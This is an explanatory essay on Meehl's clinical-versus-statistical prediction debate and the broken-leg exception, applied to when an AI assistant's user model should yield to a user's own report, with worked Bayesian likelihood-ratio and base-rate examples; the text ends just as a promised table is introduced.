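# The broken-leg exception: when a user's own report should overrule a statistical prediction

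## Predicting by formula and predicting by judgment

A statistical prediction applies a fixed rule, fitted to past cases, to a new case. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared these predictions with trained people's judgments, and the rules have usually been at least as accurate. The broken-leg exception is a recognised reason to set aside a good rule when a rare fact about one person settles the outcome. For example, if a rule predicts that someone will go to the cinema on Friday, a broken leg can settle that they won't. AI assistants are a new setting for the exception because they also make predictions about people, and those people can dispute the predictions.

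Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a long document. The assistant has a user model, which is whatever it uses to predict this particular person, from a stored profile to a trained predictor. Based on several hundred earlier exchanges, the model predicts an 80% chance that she will want a short summary. She writes that she wants a long one, with the details left in. This is a self-report, a statement by a user about their own circumstances, tastes, reasons, future behaviour or decisions. Should the assistant follow the model's prediction or her self-report?

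Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, shaped the debate behind this question with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) defines clinical judgment and statistical prediction as two ways of combining data, whatever the source. Clinical judgment means that a person combines the data in their head, perhaps after talking with colleagues, so the term applies to a bank's loan officer as well as a psychiatrist. Statistical prediction uses an equation, a table or an algorithm instead, so the same data always yield the same forecast.

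To define the terms for judging forecasts, suppose a hundred users each receive a short summary and a long one, and a log shows which one each user uses.

| Users | Number | Used the short summary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a phone | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| At a desktop, had asked for the long summary | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| At a desktop, had not asked for it | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

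If 80 of 100 users choose the short summary, a forecaster who gives every user an 80% chance of choosing it is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the cases given 80% turn out that way. But the forecast has no discrimination, because it is the same for users who choose the short summary and those who choose the long one. Splitting by device gives 96% for phones and 64% for desktops, which keeps the calibration and adds some discrimination. A forecaster who gives 60% to each of the 80 short-summary users and 40% to each of the other 20 discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

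A reference class is the group of similar cases from which a forecaster takes a percentage. A desktop user who has asked for the long summary belongs to several reference classes. Her chance of using the short summary is 80%, 64% or 20%, depending on which class the forecaster uses, and each figure is correct for its class.

### The comparisons

Sarbin followed 162 freshmen who entered the arts college at Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and college aptitude score into an equation fitted to an earlier sample. The university's counselors, most of whom had doctorates, had those two numbers plus other test scores, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form the student had filled out, and their own interview with the student. In Meehl's account, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, the counselors' predictions for men correlated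 .35 with first-quarter grades, and the equation's correlated .45. For women, the correlations were .69 and .70 respectively.

By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies of this sort, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He hedged the result because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis, and because he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were. By 1957 he had counted 27 studies. The formula did better in 17 of them, the two methods did about equally well in 10, and the clinician did better in none. Grove and Meehl (1996) wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the one exception from 1954 should have counted as a tie, because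 of inflated test statistics.

The largest tally comes from a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on matters from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000, and Grove and Meehl summarise it. The researchers called a study decisive if the formula and the clinician differed by at least 0.1 on a common effect-size scale, which is roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about even, and 8 (6%) favoured the clinician. The eight had no field or type of clinician in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how clinicians fared. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports a second meta-analysis, from 2006, in which 52% of 48 predictions favoured the formula, 38% were comparable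 and 10% favoured the clinician.

A formula hardly ever loses to expert judgment, but it wins by a useful margin only about half the time, so "formulas beat experts" slightly overstates the finding. Grove and Meehl favor the formula when the two tie because an equation costs less than a case conference. That reason does not apply when a user has volunteered her view to an assistant at no cost.

A formula can outperform clinicians and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a one-year follow-up of Pennsylvania parolees, about a quarter of whom the parole board came to regard as failures. The parole interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcomes at .06 at most. A model with three variables (type of offence, number of convictions and violations of prison rules) reached .22, which still accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Most of the studies comparing formulas with clinicians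 measured success by hit rates or correlations, and a correlation reflects only discrimination. An assistant that acts on a prediction of "80%" also needs that figure to be calibrated, and these studies offer little evidence about calibration.

### Why formulas win

People who combine evidence informally tend to make two errors that a fitted equation avoids. They weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, and their average weights are also inaccurate. Psychologists use lens-model analysis to divide a set of judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, and a consistent remainder, which should reflect any skill at recognizing patterns. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part correlates with the outcome.

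Finding the best weights for a formula matters less than one might expect. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" when its weights are the best possible for predicting the outcome, and "improper" otherwise. Grove and Meehl cite a sizable literature in which improper models do remarkably well, including models with equal or even randomly scrambled weights. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used equal weights in his 1928 parole study, which Grove and Meehl believe was the first comparison of formula and judgment. He counted how many of 21 background factors were in a prisoner's favour. Properly weighted sums performed best across the 136 studies, so the weights add something. But once the right variables are chosen, much of a formula's advantage over judgment seems to come from applying any sensible rule the same way every time.

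### Collecting data and combining them

People can be good observers even when they are poor at combining what they observe. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features and also gave it an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings had a modest but significant relation to survival. The pathologists had therefore noticed useful information on the slides that their overall ratings failed to capture.

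A formula's inputs can also be subjective. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting recovery after electroshock used 30 variables, including a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an anal or an oral character. Grove and Meehl report that the scale identified 90% of the remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

Grove and Meehl list self-descriptions among the ordinary data used for prediction, along with test results and life history. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire in which people answer true or false to hundreds of statements about themselves, consists almost entirely of self-descriptions. A psychologist can interpret an MMPI profile by eye, or a formula can combine its scores, but both methods use what the patients said about themselves. A simple formula that Goldberg published in 1965 for telling psychosis from neurosis on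 these profiles is right about 70% of the time.

The advantage of formulas in combining data therefore bears on how an assistant should combine a user's statement with other evidence, and gives it no reason to discount the statement. In the summary example, the 80% estimate came from earlier exchanges and the user's sentence is new, so an assistant that ignores it is working from incomplete data, which nobody on the statistical side of the debate recommends. This would be different if the model already had her request as an input and still arrived at 80% because her past requests for long summaries had been poor guides to what she went on to use.

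### A group's frequency and one person's chance

Gordon Allport, a personality psychologist, objected in 1942 to applying group statistics to individuals, in a passage that Meehl quoted in his book. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, that delinquent will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. A user who resents her profile might likewise object that it describes people like her rather than her.

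Meehl agreed that every case is unique but denied that this undermines the prediction. He and Grove imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, and lets him choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. There is no series of trials to average over, and the prisoner will either live or die, but anyone who wants to live takes the gun with one round. Allport's delinquent may well have a settled future in the same sense, but the parole board has to act before it learns what that future is. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill applied the objection to clinical judgment, asking how a doctor's memory of earlier patients could be any use if each patient is so different that statistics cannot apply. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, nobody had significantly improved on Meehl's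 defence since 1954.

One part of Allport's objection still holds: Grove and Meehl concede that choosing a reference class is a real problem. Their example is Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. His age, 75, sets a starting figure. A damaged heart valve raises it, a daily five-mile walk lowers it, and an enlarged ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable frequency. But stability is a matter of degree, and just ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 classes. In the table above, the 20% that seems so relevant to a user who has asked for the long summary is based on ten people.

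Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include statistics on the individual's own past, so a reference class need not consist of other people. If a model is built on several hundred of a user's own exchanges, her objection that she is different from the people in the data is much weaker, though she can still object that she has changed since last year.

Recht, whose essay appeared in September 2025, reopens the matter from another side. He accepts the record. His claim is that Meehl's way of keeping score all but guaranteed it. Let each person $i$ have recorded data $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and let a forecaster assign the prediction $p_i$. A function $S(p,y)$ scores each prediction, and the forecaster's result is the average over all $N$ people. Since a prediction may depend only on the recorded data, two people with the same data must receive the same one. Sorting people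 into groups by their data then turns the average into

$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\,\big[\,q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\,\big],$$

where $n_x$ is the size of a group and $q_x$ the share of its members with outcome 1. For any given scoring function, the best prediction for a group depends on nothing about its members except $q_x$. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap $(p-y)^2$ and is better the lower it is, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself. Whoever agrees to average scores has agreed in advance that a table of frequencies will win. Recht's name for this is metrical determinism.

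Self-reports also have a place in the derivation. In the example of the hundred users, a forecast of 80% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.160. Using separate figures for phones and desktops improves the score to 0.134, and further splitting desktop users by what they had asked for improves it to 0.110. If users' statements sort them into groups with different frequencies, a forecaster who uses those statements scores better by the actuary's own measure.

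The argument explains only part of the historical record. The winning table is the best one in hindsight, with the frequencies known. A working formula has to estimate them from earlier cases, and Recht himself lists ways this fails, including missing data and populations that change faster than anyone updates the rule. The derivation also assumes that both sides have the same data, but in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had additional data. They still seldom beat the formula, which is a finding about people that no choice of scoring rule guaranteed.

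Recht's argument is stronger when he asks whom the average serves. A person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on them than about how often the decision-maker is right. Meehl ended his book with the opposite emphasis. When a clinician insists that a case is different, Meehl advised checking how often the clinician is right when he says this, and ignoring him if the table does better: "always the actuary will have the final word." For an assistant, the two positions are closer than they look if the average covers only one user's requests. An average over all users' requests can look excellent to the company that runs the assistant even when one user with unusual tastes gets the wrong summary every time.

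### When the person predicted objects

The clinicians who disagreed with an equation in this literature were third parties, such as a counselor assessing a student or a parole interviewer assessing a prisoner. With an assistant, the prediction is disputed by the user it is about.

Dawes and colleagues sort comparisons of formula and judgment by the data available to each side. The two may have the same data or none in common, one may have everything the other has and more, or each may have something the other lacks. The last case normally applies to an assistant and its user. For example, the user knows that tomorrow's meeting will depend on the details of the document, while the model draws on a record of summaries that she has long forgotten. Dawes and colleagues call studies of this kind particularly difficult to interpret, and Grove and his colleagues excluded them from their meta-analysis,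 so the count of 64, 64 and 8 does not cover them.

The closest thing to evidence for the broken-leg exception comes from a few medical studies, mentioned by Dawes and colleagues, in which doctors who had seen the patient predicted better than the formula. A critical-care specialist who had taken the patient's history and done the physical examination predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severely ill patients. The examination may have revealed something that the system did not record. But a later version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

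The evidence that formulas predict better than human judgment also gives only weak support to some user models. Grove and Meehl insist that a procedure can be automatic without being actuarial, since an actuarial rule rests on observed frequencies. An assistant that stores the note "prefers short answers" and always applies it is as consistent as any equation, but the rule isn't actuarial if nobody has checked how often the note is right. As Recht stresses, Meehl made his claim only for questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. Whether a summary should be short or long has a short list of answers, but what a letter of condolence should contain is an open-ended question. A user who says "that isn't what I meant" about the letter is contradicting a kind of prediction that the studies comparing formulas with judgment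 never tested. Even on short-list questions, a good rule becomes less accurate as people change, and a user's objection may be the first sign of a change that the log doesn't yet show.

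## When one fact defeats a good formula, and which user reports are such facts

Meehl held that the actuary has the final word, but he also thought that people should occasionally override a good formula. His 1954 book already includes the cinema example, and in Recht's retelling the man with the broken leg is a Professor Glotz. Three years later, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl set out what makes such an override reasonable.

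### Professor X and the cinema

In the 1957 paper, a sociologist wants to predict whether Professor X will go to the cinema on a certain night. An equation that uses his age, academic specialty and introversion score gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor reports that Professor X has just broken his leg. Meehl thought no sensible sociologist would still believe the 0.90.

The equation has no term for broken legs because nobody in the sociologist's 750 cases, 500 used to build the equation and 250 to test it, had one. To estimate a factor's weight, he would need some cases with the factor and some without it. A bigger sample would help with this one injury but not with the general problem, since an equation with a variable for broken legs would still have none for burst pipes or jury service. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, quote Dawes,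 Faust and Meehl, who pointed out in 1989 that the range of events that might intervene is infinite.

The narrowest reference class, professors of his age, specialty and temperament who have just broken a leg, is empty, so the forecaster has to take the frequency from a broader one. He can still use the doctor's news, because everyone has often seen injuries and illnesses that stop people moving about keep them from activities that require it, such as going to the cinema. Using a broader class usually throws away useful information about the person, but here it loses very little, since temperament hardly affects what someone does on the night they break a leg.

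Nearly everyone in the sample could get to the cinema, so the equation mostly separated people who wanted to go from people who didn't. The broken leg takes away an ability that the sociologist could assume in all 750 cases, but it doesn't change how much Professor X likes films. An assistant that stopped recommending films after hearing about the leg would be making a mistake, because he probably wants one to watch at home.

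Because such facts are rare, they can improve a forecaster's average only slightly. If none turned up in 750 cases, the true rate is probably below about 0.4%, so a forecaster who caught every broken leg and otherwise followed the equation would correct fewer than one prediction in 200. The meta-analysis of 136 studies would have counted a gain that small as a tie. Clinicians who had more data than the formula had a chance to spot broken legs, and Grove and Meehl attributed the clinicians' eight wins to sampling error and that extra information. The record is therefore compatible with the exception but doesn't support using it often. The gain can be larger for someone with a rare but permanent condition, such as a shellfish allergy, which bears on every dinner she orders.

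An assistant also differs from the sociologist in who supplies the fact. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that there is reason to think no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can do without people who have information missing from its training data. But once a user has typed "I've broken my leg", the assistant has that information too. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable data keeps growing. A language model can also connect a broken leg with staying at home even if no earlier user with this profile mentioned one. The user is needed to report the fact, but either she or the assistant can work out what follows from it.

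### Meehl's four conditions

Meehl picked out four features of the broken leg that justify the override:

1. It is an objective fact, which other people can check with high accuracy.
2. Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect, and a huge number of cases support the link.
3. It does not interact with the other factors. Professor X stays at home whatever his age, specialty or introversion score.
4. Getting from the fact to the prediction takes no doubtful theory, only what everybody knows about legs.

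The condition about interaction needs some care. In the usual statistical sense, a broken leg does interact with introversion, since introversion affects whether people with sound legs go out and makes hardly any difference to people with broken ones. What Meehl's argument needs is that the conclusion comes out the same for every combination $x$ of the other factors:

$$P(\text{goes to the cinema} \mid x,\ \text{leg just broken}) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

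A heavy cold fails this test, because a keen filmgoer may go anyway and a less keen one may stay home. The forecaster has to weigh the cold against everything else, which people do badly.

Even a broken leg makes the outcome nearly certain only for a while. People on crutches do go to the cinema, and in a few months Professor X may be back to his usual habits. Bishop and Trout advise returning to the rule at the next prediction, unless another such fact turns up, so that one justified exception doesn't weaken the habit of using it. They give a cleaner example than Meehl's, from a psychologist they know who developed a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend. He admitted that one should correct the rule whenever it gives a dead person more than a zero chance of reoffending.

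Meehl's contrasting case is a patient, Jones, who supposedly has a problem with mother-figures. Suppose a table predicts that Jones will complete his treatment, but a clinician expects him to drop out because his therapist is an older woman. Another clinician may interview Jones and find no such problem, and no test like an X-ray can settle the disagreement. Nobody has counted how often patients with this problem drop out when their therapist is an older woman. Any effect presumably depends on how ill Jones is and how good the therapist is. The inference also relies on a theory of unconscious attachments that many psychologists reject. The clinician may still feel as sure about Jones as the sociologist does about Professor X, though the two cases have little else in common.

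Bishop and Trout explain where such certainty can come from. They want documented reasons for an override, and they warn that people easily mistake a good causal story for a documented reason. For example, Americans in the southeast buy more muscle cars than people in other regions, and stock-car racing and a local hot-rod culture readily seem to explain why. But the typical buyer also enjoys wok cooking, eats oat-bran cereal and buys flowers for special events, none of which fits the stereotype. Someone who believes the story feels that they understand the buyers and can therefore tell when a sales formula will go wrong.

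They allow experts more freedom to overrule a rule when a well-supported theory explains why it works. One rule for estimating how far a prostate cancer has spread uses the patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy score and a magnetic resonance image. Doctors understand why each of these except age is informative. An expert who notices something relevant that the rule omits, and whose theory has a good record, can sometimes beat the rule. A predictor trained on a user's clicks seldom has such a theory behind it. It may work well without anyone knowing why, so there is no theory to help an expert work out what would make it fail.

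Bishop and Trout use "broken leg problem" more broadly than Meehl did, for any case that seems to lie outside the range where a rule has proved reliable. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-variable rule for predicting violent reoffending, came mainly from research on violent patients at one Canadian psychiatric centre. It was reasonable to wonder whether it would work for criminals in the United States, and it does. Unlike a broken leg, such a doubt gives no reason to predict a different outcome. If a user complains that the assistant's other users are nothing like her, the assistant has a reason to check the model's accuracy on people like her, but not yet a reason to expect that she wants the long summary.

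### Claiming to be the exception

A clinician can accept a table and still believe that one patient is an exception to it. If 75% of patients with a certain profile improve, 25% don't, and the clinician may think that the patient in the room is one of them. Meehl allowed this, but pointed out that the claim is coherent only if the clinician doesn't make it too often. About 25 of every 100 such patients are exceptions, so a clinician who claims to have found 40 must be wrong about at least 15, unless the table is wrong.

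The same count shows how accurate the claims have to be. Following the table for all 100 patients gives 75 correct predictions. If the clinician overrides it $k$ times, and $h$ of those patients really are exceptions, the number correct becomes

$$75 + h - (k - h) = 75 + 2h - k,$$

because each justified override adds a correct prediction and each mistaken one loses one. Overriding pays only if more than half the claims are right. A clinician who chose 20 patients at random would be right about 5 of them and would bring the total down to 65. One who was right about 12 of the 20 would raise it to 79. Beyond 50 overrides, the clinician does worse than the table even after finding every exception. With a prediction of 0.90, like Professor X's, only ten cases in a hundred are exceptions, so the claims have to be right more than five times as often as a random pick.

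A newly broken leg easily meets that standard, and few other reasons do. Meehl advised overriding the formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom." Bishop and Trout report that people usually find more of these exceptions than there are, and recommend resisting an override well past the point where resisting feels reasonable.

One user's objection is no evidence that users claim to be exceptions too often, but an assistant can count objections across all its users. Suppose its model gives 1,000 people a 75% chance of preferring short summaries, and 400 of them say they prefer long ones. Either at least 150 of them are mistaken about what they prefer, or 75% is too high for this group. The assistant can't tell which from the number of objections alone. Meehl's clinician had little reason to blame the table, because it summarised recorded outcomes.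 A company that infers preferences from clicks may never have checked its 75% against anything users would accept as the right answer.

### Five kinds of user report

Only some of what users tell an assistant about themselves resembles the doctor's news about Professor X. The table shows whether five kinds of self-report meet Meehl's conditions.

| Report | Can others check it? | Is its link to the outcome nearly perfect? | Does the conclusion hold whatever the other factors are? | Does it avoid doubtful theory? |
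|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular fact: "I now have a shellfish allergy" | Yes, with medical tests | Yes, for whether she will eat prawns | Yes | Yes |
| A present liking or feeling: "I don't like this draft" | No | Yes for the moment, less so later | Mostly | Yes |
| A reason or general taste: "I care most about price" | Partly, against past purchases | No | No | No |
| A forecast: "I will go every morning" | Only afterwards | No | No | No |
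| A decision: "I am giving up meat" | Her words, but not her resolve | Close for tonight, looser over months | Partly | Mostly |

The shellfish allergy is as close to a broken leg as anything a user is likely to report. It rules out prawns even if she has always ordered them and loves them as much as ever. She says "now", so the allergy is new, which is why the model's data don't already show it. Other reports of this kind are "I moved to Leeds last week" and "I've already read that book".

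Facts of this kind differ in how long they last and in which predictions they overrule. "I'm cooking for six" expires after dinner, while an allergy may last for life. Bishop and Trout recommend building proven exceptions into a better rule when that is simple enough, and an assistant can do this for an allergy by adding one line to the user's profile. A prawn allergy means the user won't eat prawns, but the model's predictions about the rest of the menu are as good as before. She may still buy prawns if she is shopping for her parents.

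Meehl's conditions concern only prediction, so they leave out the harm a mistake could do. Because of that harm, an assistant can be right to act on a report that is far less certain than a broken leg. Wrongly dismissing a user's prawn allergy could put her in hospital, while wrongly believing in it would only keep her from eating prawns, so the assistant should leave them out of her meal plan even if it has some doubt about the diagnosis.

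"I care most about price" is the same kind of claim as the one about Jones. It attributes a general disposition to someone to explain what they do, though here the user plays the clinician and describes herself. It may look more useful than a report of an allergy because it seems to apply to every purchase, but its effect depends on nearly everything else. Price may decide which rice she buys and have no influence on which surgeon she chooses. Her past purchases may contradict the remark, although she could reply that she had less choice then, or more money. The remark can still be useful as one input among many, like the true-or-false answers in the MMPI, but it can't replace the model's prediction.

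The same words can also be an instruction. A user who says that she cares most about price while looking at a list of flights may simply be asking for the cheapest first, rather than offering a theory of her own behaviour. If so, evidence that she has often paid extra for a morning departure doesn't show that she is wrong about how she wants the list sorted. An assistant has to work out which she means before it can apply Meehl's conditions.

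When a user says "I will go every morning" about a new gym, she is making a prediction. She has combined her enthusiasm, her working hours and her opinion of her willpower in her head, as a clinician would, and her prediction competes with a formula based on how often she went to her last gym. She hasn't said why this time should be different, but she may have a reason, and the assistant can ask. If the gym has just opened on the ground floor of her building, that is a particular fact which the old attendance record doesn't reflect. It's better evidence than the forecast she derived from it, but it isn't a broken leg, because people also skip gyms in their own buildings.

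### Where feelings and decisions strain the comparison

A user's report that "I don't like this draft" fails Meehl's demand for a checkable fact but does well on his other demands. If the question is whether she will be content with the draft as it stands, her dislike nearly settles it, and that inference requires no theory of personality. A model that had given the draft an 85% chance of pleasing her was estimating what she can now report directly.

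A user's report becomes less reliable as the question moves away from what she has in front of her. "I'm not in the mood for a comedy" is a good guide to tonight's film but a poor guide to next week's. Expecting to like something she hasn't seen is also different from reacting to something she has. The user who asked for a long summary was reporting what she wanted, and it is hard to contradict her about that. But her request may also rest on a prediction that she will find the details useful, and that prediction could be wrong, just as people who join a gym often overestimate how often they will go.

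A user's report of a decision also differs from the doctor's report of Professor X's broken leg. The doctor's report had no effect on the leg, and Professor X would have stayed at home even if the doctor had told nobody. When a user announces that she is giving up meat, her decision is one of the causes of what happens next, and saying it aloud may strengthen her resolve. Her past orders predate the decision, so an assistant can't assume that she will keep ordering meat as often as before. Philosophers disagree about whether other people should treat such an announcement as evidence at all.

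Business forecasters already count some decisions as broken legs. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a supply shortage, a recent change in trend and a planned promotion as examples of "broken-leg" cues. The promotion is the firm's own decision. It usually has a budget and a start date, so a sales forecaster can rely on it more than an assistant can rely on a resolution someone made after watching a documentary. A decision is also a better guide to the near future than to the distant future. Someone who gave up meat this morning will very probably not order steak tonight, but what she'll be eating in six months is much less certain.

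An assistant can also influence whether the user keeps to her decision. If it keeps suggesting steak because the model still gives steak an 80% chance, she may give in, and the prediction will be logged as correct. If it switches to lentils, she is more likely to keep to her decision, and the override will look right in the log. The sociologist's equation had no such influence on Professor X. When a model's output affects the choice it predicts, a high hit rate can't show that the user was wrong about what she would otherwise have done.

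Some of a user's decisions are carried out by the assistant. If she says "make it the long one", and the prediction is about which summary she will receive, her decision settles the outcome once the assistant complies. Whether she will be glad of it is still a matter for prediction.

### Must the fact be public, or only reliable?

Taken literally, Meehl's requirement that the fact be objective and checkable excludes every report of a feeling. Whether it should exclude them depends on the requirement's purpose.

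One answer is that the fact has to be public, so that someone other than the person reporting it can check it. Jones shows the danger of accepting less. If the clinician's own certainty were enough, any disagreement with the table could count as a broken leg, and nothing would keep the number of exceptions down to what the table allows. Floyd Allport, Gordon's older brother, drew a similar line for self-reports in his 1924 textbook *Social Psychology*. He approved of questionnaires for self-study only if the questions concerned overt acts rather than feelings, motives or intentions, and the person could be objective about himself, free from rationalization. He wanted answers about what people do, not the traits they believe they have. By his standard, a user's likings, reasons, forecasts and decisions are all poor evidence, and only reports of particular facts come close to meeting it.

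The other answer is that publicity matters only because public facts are easy to get right. The sociologist in Meehl's story takes the doctor's word for the broken leg without examining it, and he is right to, because family doctors are seldom wrong about broken legs. If users are seldom wrong about whether they like something they have just read, an assistant has the same reason to take their word. *Personality Data*, a chapter from a psychology textbook, states the principle behind self-rating questionnaires: "the world's best expert about your personality is very probably you." The chapter then questions whether people do know themselves better than anyone else does. But the principle is more plausible for a user's reaction to a draft than for her personality, which other people can also observe.

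Meehl's own remarks give the second answer some support. In a passage from the 1954 book that Recht quotes, Meehl grants that a clinician's brain may have a special ability to notice the unusual that the statistical techniques of the time lacked. He asks the clinician to make a guess definite enough to test, after which "we can check up on him actuarially," but not to explain how the ability works. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1998 experiment which suggests that people can check sources against results even when they can't inspect the sources themselves. Business students forecast a series of figures, some with correct rumours about where it would go next, some with false rumours and some with none. They made good use of the correct rumours and soon recognised the false ones, presumably by watching what the series did. But they could eventually check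 a rumour against the series, and there is no comparable check on whether a user really disliked a draft.

Reliability seems to be a better requirement than publicity, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for trusting a report. Age is a public fact that a birth certificate can settle, but an unchecked claim to be over eighteen is weak evidence when a service turns minors away, because some people have a reason to lie. A headache is private, yet people are hardly ever wrong about having one. An assistant usually can't check a shellfish allergy either. If it accepts the user's report, it is relying on the fact that people rarely invent or imagine allergies, and a skeptic can reasonably ask how rare such false reports are.

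Someone who wants broken-leg facts to be publicly checkable can reply that reliability has to be measured, and that for reports of feelings the available measures are indirect. A researcher can ask the same person again later, but she may repeat a wrong answer, or give a different one because her feelings have changed. The researcher can also check whether she goes on to use the draft, but people use drafts they dislike when a deadline is near. Public facts don't have this problem, which is a fair reason to be more careful with reports of feelings than with reports of allergies.

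Whether a broken-leg fact must be public or only reliable, a user's reasons and forecasts don't qualify. Even if she is the best available witness to how much price matters to her, what she says about it is only loosely connected with what she'll buy, and the connection varies with the product. The choice between publicity and reliability matters mainly for present feelings, and for whether someone who announces a decision has really made it. If reliability is enough, a user who dislikes a draft that the model rated at 85% should get a new one. If the fact has to be public, the assistant must weigh her remark as evidence against the 85%, which requires an estimate of how often people who say such things are wrong.

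## How far a single report should move a prediction

To weigh a user's remark against its own prediction, an assistant needs to know how often people make such a remark when it is true and how often they make it when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. Suppose that 60% of users who dislike a draft say so, and that 3% of users who like a draft also say they dislike it, perhaps because they have mixed up two versions. The ratio of 20 determines how far "I don't like this draft" should lower a predicted 85% chance that the draft will please the user.

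### The rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $C$ and a report $R$,

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

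The odds after the report (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. In the draft example, the model gives a 15% chance that the user dislikes the draft, so the prior odds are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives posterior odds of about 3.5, or a 78% chance that she dislikes it. The chance that she likes it falls from 85% to 22%.

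According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the result only through the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't matter whether the report is common or rare. A professor with a 0.90 chance of going to the cinema each evening would go on 90,000 of 100,000 evenings and stay at home on 10,000. If a doctor reports a newly broken leg on 100 of the evenings, and the professor stays at home on 99 of those, the report is strong evidence even though it accompanies just under 1% of the evenings at home, because it accompanies only one of the 90,000 evenings out. The likelihood ratio, which divides the first frequency by the second, is 891.

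The same formula shows how strong a report has to be before an assistant should drop a prediction. Let the model give an outcome the probability $p$, and let the user report that it won't happen. The prior odds of her claim are $(1-p)/p$. If the assistant stops acting on the prediction once its probability falls to a threshold $t$, the odds of her claim have to reach $(1-t)/t$. The likelihood ratio $L$ must therefore satisfy

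$$L \;\geq\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

| Model's prediction | Ratio needed to lower it to 50% | To 20% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 149 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 396 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 891 |
| 99% | 99 | 396 | 9,801 |

The statistical prediction that Professor X will go to the cinema is 0.90. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 against his going lowers it to 0.50, while lowering it to 0.01 takes a ratio of about 890. The two ratios are easy to confuse because "overturning" a prediction can mean either change. A broken leg is strong enough evidence for the larger one. If he says only that he is tired, and people say this three times as often before staying in as before going out, the prediction drops to 0.75, so he is still likely to go.

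A user's report can therefore be much weaker evidence than a broken leg and still justify changing what an assistant does. If the assistant is choosing between a short summary and a long one, and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Any contrary report with a likelihood ratio above 4 is then enough to bring an 80% prediction below the threshold. The threshold moves when one mistake is worse than the other.

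Nobody will know most of these ratios exactly, but a rough range is sometimes enough. If the ratio for a broken leg is between 500 and 5,000, Professor X's chance of going is between 0.2% and 1.8%, and a more exact figure isn't needed. But if a weaker report has a ratio between 3 and 6, an 80% prediction falls to between 40% and 57%, and the assistant can't tell which summary to write without a better estimate or an answer from the user.

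### Why most claimed exceptions can be false

Even fairly reliable reports can be wrong most of the time if what they claim is rare. Suppose a formula makes predictions in 1,000 cases, and 20 of them (2%) are real exceptions. If people report 90% of those exceptions, they make 18 genuine claims. If they also claim an exception in 8% of the other 980 cases, they add about 78 false claims. Only 18 of the roughly 96 claims, or 19%, are then genuine.

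An assistant that accepted every claim would do worse than one that always followed the formula. The formula alone gets 980 cases right. Accepting every claim would correct 18 errors but introduce 78, leaving 920 right. If users made false claims in only 0.1% of ordinary cases, there would be about one false claim instead of 78, and about 95% of claims would be genuine. Accepting all of them would then get 997 cases right.

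In general, let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are real exceptions, $s$ the share of exceptions that someone reports, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that bring a false claim. Then

$$\text{share of claims that are genuine} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In medical and psychological testing, this quantity is called the positive predictive value (Vrieze, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*). The table keeps $s$ at 90% and varies the other two.

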